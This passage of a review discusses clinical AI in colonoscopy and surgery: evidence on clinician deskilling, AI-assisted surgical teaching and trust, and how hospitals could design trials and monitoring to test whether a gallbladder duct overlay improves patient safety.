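A clinician's loss of skill can go unnoticed for as long as the tool works. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80% of adenomas, the software marks 90%, and she accepts every correct mark. If their misses are independent, together they miss 2%. If her own detection rate drops to 60%, together they miss 4%, but without the software she misses 40% instead of 20%.

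In two of the first eight pituitary operations in the London series, the computer didn't start properly. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, write that surgeons need their own skill most when bleeding hides the view or a device breaks down, and that software trained on routine operations may be least reliable at those moments. They also write that nobody has yet established that AI erodes manual skill in cardiac surgery.

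An experienced surgeon can lose a skill, whereas a trainee who has always worked with an AI overlay may never acquire it. To detect a loss, researchers can compare a doctor's unaided work before and after months with the tool. Trainees normally improve with time, so their unaided results may rise and still be worse than if they had trained without the tool. To detect this, researchers also need a comparison group of trainees who have not used it. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could become a crutch for trainees and hide a lack of skill until someone takes it away.

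### The Polish colonoscopy study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp detection software in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers retrospectively compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

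| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). That reduction in odds would lower a detection rate of 28.4% to about 21.5%.

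Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, but they didn't measure any of these. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same, at 0.06, and doctors found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight after. The decline in detection therefore seems to have been mostly in less dangerous growths, though the study was too small to rule out an effect on finding cancers.

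### Objections and replies

The comparison between the earlier and later periods was not randomised. The later group included more men, which should have raised detection, but its median age was 59, compared with 62 in the earlier group, and doctors find far more adenomas in older people. The researchers adjusted for age only by splitting patients at 60, so a shift from patients in their seventies to those in their early sixties could still have lowered the later detection rate. The reason for the colonoscopy was also unknown for 37% of patients.

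The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers explain that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they accept that this could have distorted the result. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Their total workload may have grown less than the number of colonoscopies did, though, because the study counted only diagnostic ones.

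Different patients or hurried doctors would also have lowered detection on the days with AI. Consistent with this, the detection rate on those days was 25.3%, no higher than before the software was introduced. But deskilling could also explain this result, because doctors still do part of the searching when the AI is on.

The drop also varied between centres. At one centre, detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6%. Without that centre, the overall drop would have been 4.5 points and, by a simple test, not statistically significant. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean. A centre that has just had three unusually good months will tend to do worse in the next three.

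The researchers justify the short study period by arguing that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change for other reasons within a few months. But if three months is too short for these doctors' skills to change, it is probably also too short for AI to erode them. A change in attention seems more likely than a loss of skill, and it might reverse quickly.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggest that doctors may have moved their effort to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is unavailable or wrong. The Polish team, replying to this and other letters, called its study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

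The team also argues that randomised trials may exaggerate AI's benefit if doctors in the comparison group have lost skill by using AI on other patients. That can't explain every gain. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a cluster-randomised study in which adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at American veterans' facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that did not use it.

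### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen and colleagues ran a prospective trial with 13 Norwegian endoscopists, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Together they did 5,013 colonoscopies. The trial measured the share of these in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
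| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop of about five percentage points, so the trial is evidence against a large lasting loss but not against a small one.

The inexperienced doctors' higher rate in the last phase can be explained by which of them did the most colonoscopies, so it doesn't show that they learned from the AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in that phase, and those who did the most had mostly started with high rates. If each doctor had kept her original rate, the group's rate would have been 35.8%, almost exactly what the researchers found.

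For this group, the last phase came an average of 17 months after the first. If trainees would normally improve over that time, the flat result could mean that AI slowed their learning. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether trainees failed to acquire some skill.

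Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. The studies also measured different outcomes. The Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show whether doctors accustomed to AI miss more tiny adenomas, whereas the Polish study would.

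A three-year Japanese study makes the first explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a hospital where half the examination rooms had AI. Like the Polish doctors, they sometimes worked with AI and sometimes without it, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those who already found many adenomas improved, while the others stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre and that the system's developers were on the research team. Over three years, doctors may have improved for reasons unrelated to AI, which could have hidden some deskilling.

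In a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East dispute the reassuring interpretation. They point out that high-grade adenomas made up 4.6% of findings without AI and 3.0% with it, while invasive cancers made up 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it. They suspect that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths.

The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* gives counts that make the difference look smaller: doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, in two groups of 2,356 patients. The percentages therefore can't be shares of patients. They appear to be shares of all the growths found, which would fall whenever AI added small, harmless ones. The difference in cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss, because chance alone would produce one that large only about one time in 30. But the cancers averaged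 2 cm across, so even a distracted doctor would find them hard to overlook, and the researchers attribute the difference to unmeasured differences between the patients.

### Teaching surgeons with AI

AI can also help people learn a skill if it comments on their performance instead of doing part of the task for them. In *Artificial intelligence–augmented human instruction and surgical simulation performance*, Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial of three ways to teach 88 Canadian medical students to remove brain tumours on a virtual reality simulator. One group received spoken feedback from an AI tutor, and a second heard the same wording from a human instructor. In the third group, the instructor saw the AI's error data but decided how to explain each problem.

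Everyone practised six times and then did a more realistic operation. AJMC's *How the Human Touch Boosts AI Surgical Training* gives the average expertise scores for that operation, on which higher is better:

| Teaching | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | −0.35 | −0.45 to −0.24 |
| Instructor using the AI's words | −0.32 | −0.43 to −0.21 |
| Instructor tailoring feedback to the AI's data | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |

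Students who received tailored feedback also had lower scores for the risk of bleeding and injury than those with the AI tutor. In the second group, a human voice alone made little difference. The benefit seems to have come from the instructor's freedom to adapt the feedback, though students who received tailored feedback also reported more mental effort and frustration.

However, *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial with the same AI tutor, found that AI feedback led to greater gains than an expert's feedback alone. Together, the trials suggest that instructors benefit from data on a student's errors and that students benefit from having someone interpret the data.

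An AI tutor can also teach unintended habits. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) analysed an experiment with 46 medical students. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Extended Reality in the Training of Vascular Surgeons*, those taught by AI removed less of the healthy tissue but worked more slowly and moved their dominant hand less quickly. They may have learned to be safe by being overcautious, which would matter if a patient were bleeding during a real operation.

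Only a test without the guidance can show what a trainee has learned, because a trainee who follows a prompt at every step can finish an operation without understanding the anatomy or knowing what to do when something goes wrong. The simulator trial shows independent skill only if the feedback was off during the final operation, which is unclear from AJMC's account. Velicki and colleagues recommend that simulations also include incorrect prompts, loss of navigation and emergency conversion to open surgery, because a trainee who does well on a routine operation may be unable to handle these.

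### Trust and confidence over time

Clinicians' response to a tool can change within a day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies at the University of Montreal's hospital:

| | First three procedures of the day | Later procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection with AI | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Adenoma detection without AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |

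The AI's apparent benefit disappeared in the later procedures. Tiredness alone should have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI, so doctors may have begun to ignore its alerts, although the rates can't confirm this.

In the earlier Kenyan study, clinicians left fewer serious alerts unresolved over several months, but only after Penda had improved the software and begun coaching them. This is some evidence that people can learn to rely more on good advice, but it doesn't show that they would do so on their own.

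The best evidence here on trust after a visible failure is the online pituitary experiment, which covered a single session. Clinicians' trust fell as the outlines got worse and partly recovered on the final clip, so trust seems to follow the AI's recent performance. A surgeon whose patient had been injured might react much more strongly.

Clinicians also notice the AI's false marks far more readily than missed adenomas. Half of the respondents in a survey reported by the limbic complained of too many false positives. Experience could therefore make clinicians sceptical of the marks but leave them too trusting of unmarked areas.

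Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured confidence, so they can't show whether it falls along with skill. It may well not, because a doctor could hardly notice a decline like the one in the Polish study from her own work, especially as nobody tells her about the adenomas she missed. The Polish endoscopists did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the later period. Each would have found adenomas in about ten patients at the old detection rate and in seven or eight at the new one. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, which could reveal a decline across a department that none of its doctors had noticed.

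## What a study of patient safety would need to measure

To show whether a tool makes patients safer, researchers have to connect what the screen showed with what the surgeon did and what happened to the patient. Comparing detection rates with the tool on and off can reveal that a department's skill is declining, but it can't show whether patients are safer. Cosma and colleagues found no randomised trial of AI in gallbladder surgery that compared patients' outcomes.

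Suppose a group of hospitals wants to study how their surgical software affects patient safety. The software outlines the cystic duct and the common bile duct on a second screen when the surgeon presses a pedal.

### Recording a single decision

In this study, the surgeon pauses with the overlay off at the most dangerous moment, just before she clips and cuts the cystic duct. She points to the structure she believes is the duct, says what she plans to do next, and gives the probability that she is right as a percentage. Then she presses the pedal, looks at the outlines and states her final decision. This repeats the two-step experiment in the operating theatre. Researchers can measure surgeons' calibration from percentages, but not from ratings of 1 to 5.

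| Record | Source | Why the study needs it |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement and confidence | Surgeon's spoken answer, overlay off | Separates errors the overlay caused from errors it failed to correct |
| Advice shown | Recording of the second screen, with time, confidence score and software version | Reveals outlines that were wrong, late or missing |
| Final action | Video of the operation | The surgeon may not do what she said she would |
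| Reason for any override | Short form straight after the operation | Separates a caught mistake from an outline she never looked at |
| Correct answer | Three independent surgeons | Allows scoring of both surgeon and software |
| Near misses | The same three surgeons | Captures errors that did not injure anyone |
| Patient outcomes | Hospital records and a national registry | Captures injuries, including late ones |

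The pause could prevent injuries by itself, because it makes the surgeon look again before she cuts. Surgeons in the comparison group therefore have to pause and answer the same questions without the overlay. The study then measures the effect of the overlay alone, though it may understate what a hospital would gain by introducing the pause and the overlay together.

The three judges watch the main camera's recording, which has no outlines on it, and don't know which group the patient was in. They can also use what the surgeon saw later in the operation and any X-ray of the bile ducts. Nobody who labelled videos for the software should be a judge, since they might share its mistakes. Cosma and colleagues recommend that judges work independently, that researchers report how often the judges agree, and that labels preserve real uncertainty, so judges must be allowed to answer "cannot tell".

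The study needs to measure other patient outcomes as well as bile duct injury. A surgeon who is unsure of the anatomy can leave part of the gallbladder behind or switch to open surgery. If the overlay made surgeons do this much more often, injuries might fall while other complications rose. The hospitals therefore also count bile leaks, repeat operations, deaths and these changes of plan. Some injuries narrow the duct in a way that only becomes apparent later, so the study needs the registry.

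Estimating the two reliance rates from these records would take many operations. Suppose the surgeon's first judgement is wrong in 1% of operations and the overlay in 5%, independently of each other. In 1,000 operations, the overlay could correct the surgeon about ten times and mislead her about 50 times. Ten cases are far too few to estimate how often surgeons accept a correction.

### Simulation with planted errors

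Researchers can produce as many disagreements as they want in a simulation. In *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation*, Hirst, Philippou and colleagues (2019) set out IDEAL, a five-stage framework for evaluating new operations and devices (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term Study). They ask that, before treating the first patient, researchers do every feasible study that could reveal an avoidable or predictable risk.

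In the gallbladder study, surgeons first make the same decision on recorded operations, some with planted errors in the overlay. In one clip, the overlay labels the common bile duct as the cystic duct. In another, the common bile duct has no outline. Some wrong outlines have a high confidence score and others a low one, to test whether the score helps surgeons catch mistakes. Some clips show badly inflamed gallbladders. A second group of surgeons sees all the clips without the overlay but gets the same chance to reconsider.

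Researchers need roughly 246 decisions in which the surgeon was first right and the overlay wrong to estimate relative self-reliance to within five percentage points, assuming it is about 80%. If each surgeon judges 40 clips, four of them with a planted error, and is initially right on 80% of those four, she contributes an average of 3.2 such decisions. The study then needs about 77 surgeons, and somewhat more in practice because decisions by the same surgeon tend to be similar.

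This stage can show how surgeons respond to each kind of error and whether their confidence falls when the overlay is wrong. It can't show how many patients would be injured, because surgeons watching a video know that no patient is at risk, and they can't move the camera or free more tissue to check the overlay.

Researchers can't ethically plant errors in a live operation. Suppose they showed a false outline in 100 operations, one surgeon in 20 followed it, and half of those noticed the error in time. Two or three patients would have a duct injury, compared with 0.3 at the usual rate. Those patients would gain nothing from the false outline, and researchers can study much the same question in a simulation. A patient's consent wouldn't make the risk reasonable, and warning the surgeon about the false outline would spoil the experiment.

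Cosma and colleagues recommend that live studies measure how surgeons recover from "deliberately sampled model failures". Researchers can do this safely by selecting operations in which the software failed on its own.

### Silent running in the operating theatre

In the next stage, the software analyses live video while its outlines stay hidden from the surgical team. *AI as an intervention* recommends such silent trials because they show how a model behaves in conditions that differ from its training, without affecting patients' care. If the hospitals run the software on 300 consecutive patients and its outline is seriously wrong in 5%, they will know that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. They will also learn how often the computer crashes or lags behind the video.

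*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation of this kind. Radiologists did not see the AI's output, and the researchers used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents. Surgical examples are much smaller. SurgFlow, a system in the review by Cosma and colleagues, had processed three gallbladder operations this way.

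Surgeons in the study still pause and state their own judgement during silent running, so researchers can begin to measure whether surgeons and software make the same mistakes. But surgeons make mistakes so rarely that the hospitals would also need to run the software on old videos of operations in which a duct was cut.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that, before live use, researchers must document how the software performs on difficult images, such as scans distorted by metal. For a gallbladder overlay, these would include images obscured by blood, smoke or a smeared lens. When the software can't interpret the picture, it should show no overlay, and the second screen should explain why.

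*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites work by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance on silent evaluation and wide variation in what researchers mean by the term. The hospitals should at least state who could see the output and whether the software changed during the test. They also need a rule for what to do if someone reviewing a recording spots a duct injury that the surgical team missed.

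A study that runs the overlay silently can't reveal over-reliance, because surgeons don't see its advice. An overlay that is wrong in 1% of operations might be more dangerous than one that is wrong in 5%, if surgeons never notice the first overlay's errors and always notice the second's.

### Small supervised use

Surgeons then start using the overlay on patients, at first with an engineer in the room. IDEAL divides this work into three steps. First, a single team tries the device on one or a few patients. The team then treats a few dozen patients while continuing to modify the device. Finally, surgeons at several hospitals treat a larger group, commonly more than 100 patients, to agree on how to use the device and see how long it takes to learn.

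The pituitary series by Khan and colleagues belongs to the first step, and they plan to move to the second with more surgical teams. The gallbladder hospitals could copy several of their precautions. Before the first operation, the team practised on a simulator and heard about the system's limitations. Just before each case, someone checked the video input, the outlines and the pedals. The researchers also logged every change to the system.

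*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) provides the 27-item DECIDE-AI checklist. Under this checklist, researchers should report how often users departed from the advice, why they did so, and whether the advice changed anyone's mind. They should also report the rate and apparent cause of significant errors, their possible effect on patients, and the date of and reason for each modification.

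The 151 experts who developed DECIDE-AI left out trust because they knew of no generally accepted way to measure it in this setting. No item covers users' confidence before and after the advice, so the gallbladder study would go beyond the checklist. A team can complete every item and still have run a poor study, because the checklist covers only what researchers report.

Supervised use works well for finding practical problems, such as a badly placed screen or an outline that appears too late, but it can't establish that the overlay is safe. Even if the overlay tripled the rate of duct injury from 0.3% to 0.9%, there would be a 64% chance of seeing no injuries in 50 operations. Vasey and colleagues make a comparison group optional at this stage partly because such small studies can rarely settle whether a tool works.

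### How large a randomised trial would have to be

A randomised comparison can show whether the overlay changes the injury rate. Hirst and colleagues advise running the comparison soon after the device has stopped changing and before it is widely used, because surgeons who have already made up their minds about it may refuse randomisation.

Suppose that 0.3% of patients have a major duct injury without the overlay, which is within the range Cosma and colleagues give, and that the overlay halves this to 0.15%. The number of patients needed in each group is

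n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the injury rates without and with the overlay. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.842 to 80% power, meaning a four in five chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these rates,

n = 7.85 × (0.002991 + 0.001498) ÷ 0.00000225 ≈ 15,700

The two groups together would contain about 31,300 patients, but the result would depend on only about 70 injuries, 47 without the overlay and 23 or 24 with it. The trial also assumes a large benefit, with the overlay preventing half of injuries. If it prevented a quarter, each group would need about 73,000 patients.

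The formula applies if patients are individually randomised to surgery with or without the overlay. The same surgeon would then operate both with and without it. If surgeons learned to recognise the common duct by using the overlay, they would use that knowledge in the other operations too, and the trial would underestimate the benefit. Randomising surgeons avoids this, and randomising whole hospitals also prevents surgeons from passing on what they have learned to colleagues in the other group.

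Both options require more patients, because the results of one surgeon's patients tend to be alike. A hundred patients of one surgeon therefore provide less information than a hundred patients of a hundred surgeons. Researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per surgeon or hospital and ρ (rho) measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical outcomes. With 100 patients per surgeon and a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.01, or 1.99, which about doubles the trial.

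| What chance assigns | Patients in each surgeon's or hospital's group (m) | ρ | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patients | – | – | 15,700 |
| Surgeons | 100 | 0.01 | 31,200 |
| Surgeons | 100 | 0.001 | 17,200 |
| Hospitals | 500 | 0.01 | 93,800 |
| Hospitals | 500 | 0.001 | 23,500 |

Because the injury is so rare, even a ρ of 0.01 implies large differences between surgeons. Their true injury rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.55 percentage points around an average of 0.3%, so most would hardly ever injure a duct and a few would do so often. The true ρ may well be lower. The hospitals should estimate it from past records before they fix the size of the trial, since the table shows how much the required size depends on it.

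If 100 hospitals each perform 250 suitable operations a year, they could enrol 31,300 patients in about 15 months. Randomising surgeons, with a ρ of 0.01, would require 62,300 patients, and enrolling them would take two and a half years.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for final reports of randomised trials. Researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, how they handled poor-quality input, and how the algorithm's output contributed to decisions. They should also report any analysis of the system's errors, or explain why they didn't do one.

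The detailed records would be valuable for that last analysis. If the overlay halved injuries, 23 or 24 patients in its group would still be injured. For each, researchers could check whether the surgeon had first pointed to the right duct, what the outline showed, and whether she then changed her mind. They could then report an average benefit and also count the injuries that probably resulted from wrong advice.

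### Ways around the rarity of injuries

Hospitals that can't run a trial of this size have three main alternatives. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the overlay and introduces it at a randomly assigned time. Each hospital provides its own comparison, and all of them eventually get the overlay, which may make them easier to recruit. But most operations with the overlay take place late in the trial. If surgeons also received better cameras or training during those years, the effect on injuries would be hard to separate from the overlay's. Every hospital also has to adopt the device before anyone knows whether it works, and the trial still needs a very large number of patients.

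A registry collects routine data on everyone who has the operation, so it can follow hundreds of thousands of patients for years at low cost. Its weakness is that surgeons choose when to turn the overlay on. Suppose it has no effect at all, and surgeons use it in 30% of easy operations and 80% of difficult ones:

| | Easy operations (0.15% injured) | Difficult operations (0.9% injured) | Injuries | Injury rate |
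|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay on | 24,000 | 16,000 | 180 | 0.45% |
| Overlay off | 56,000 | 4,000 | 120 | 0.20% |

The same kind of bias as in the sepsis example makes the overlay appear to more than double the risk. Hirst and colleagues recommend running a randomised trial inside a registry, so that the overlay is assigned at random and the registry provides the outcome data.

The third option is to count near misses on video, such as when a surgeon puts a clip on the wrong duct and then removes it. If near misses occurred in 5% of operations and the overlay halved them, a trial would need about 900 patients per group, or 1,800 with the same design effect. Having three judges review each operation would be a lot of work, but far less than enrolling 30,000 patients.

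Fewer near misses would not necessarily mean fewer injuries. A near miss is an error that somebody caught. If a misplaced outline reassured surgeons who would otherwise have stopped to check, some near misses would become injuries, and the count of near misses would fall. Judges should therefore count every approach to the wrong structure, whether or not the surgeon stopped in time. They also can't define a near miss as cutting outside the zone the software marks as safe, because surgeons who can see the zone will stay inside it even if it is misplaced.

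Cosma and colleagues suggest combining these methods, with randomised or stepped introduction across hospitals, blinded judges to assess the videos and a registry to record injuries. Researchers would then use near misses for an early estimate of the effect on safety, and later check it against the injuries in the registry.

### What override rates leave out

Two hospitals can have very different risks even if their surgeons override the software's advice equally often. Suppose each hospital performs 1,000 operations, the advice is wrong in 100 of them, and surgeons override it 100 times. Surgeons at one hospital might override all the wrong advice, while those at the other follow all the wrong advice and override only correct advice. Hospitals may still be tempted to use the override rate as a measure of safety because software can log it automatically.

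| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital B | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Two hospitals can have the same override rate of 10% even if surgeons in one catch every mistake the software makes, while surgeons in the other follow every mistake and reject only good advice. Similarly, if overrides fall from 10% to 5%, the software may have improved or surgeons may have stopped checking it.

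The log also omits some of the most dangerous cases. If the software doesn't outline the common duct, the surgeon has no advice to override, and the count won't reflect an injury that follows. If she never looks at the second screen, the log may record that she agreed with the software.

To interpret the rate, hospitals need the judges' answer for each disagreement and for a random sample of the operations in which surgeon and software agreed. Wrong advice that a surgeon followed can only be found among the agreements. If 1% of 9,000 such operations involved wrong advice, judging a random 5% of them would turn up four or five cases, which is enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to measure it precisely.

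### After a software update

A trial tests one version of the software, and the manufacturer may replace it before the results appear. Liu and colleagues warn that even small software changes can seriously affect safety, and call for clear version records and continued surveillance.

A new version can be more accurate on average and still cause new problems. Suppose the old version is wrong on 50 of 1,000 test clips and the new one on 40. The new version might have fixed 35 of the old errors and introduced 25 others. Surgeons who have learned where the old version fails would not expect the new errors. Before installing an update, the hospitals should run both versions on the same library of recorded operations and examine every clip on which the answers differ. They can then run the new version for a few weeks without showing surgeons its output, while the surgeons continue to use the old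 one.

Duct injuries are too rare to give early warning of a problem once surgeons start using the new version. A hospital that performs 250 operations a year would expect fewer than one. If an update doubled the injury rate to 0.6%, about 22% of such hospitals would still have no injuries in the following year. Near misses are more common, so a change in their rate can be detected sooner. Researchers would need about 430 operations with each version to detect a rise in near misses from 5% to 10%, and several hospitals together could collect that many within weeks.

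The hospitals should track at least the following, separately for each version:

- failed starts, delays and operations in which the software showed no outline
- wrong outlines, in a random sample that independent surgeons judge
- overrides and agreements, with the judges' answer for each one sampled
- surgeons' confidence when they followed a wrong outline
- near misses, changes to open or partial surgery, and duct injuries

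They should also break these figures down by camera system, the difficulty of the operation and the surgeon's experience, since an update could help with easy operations but do harm in difficult ones. A new camera can change the software's performance as much as new code can, so it should trigger the same checks.

Hirst and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on the safety signals that will trigger an analysis. The hospitals could also decide what would make them return to the previous version of the overlay or switch it off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine practice. To check that surgeons can still operate well without the overlay, the hospitals should keep recording some operations performed without it.
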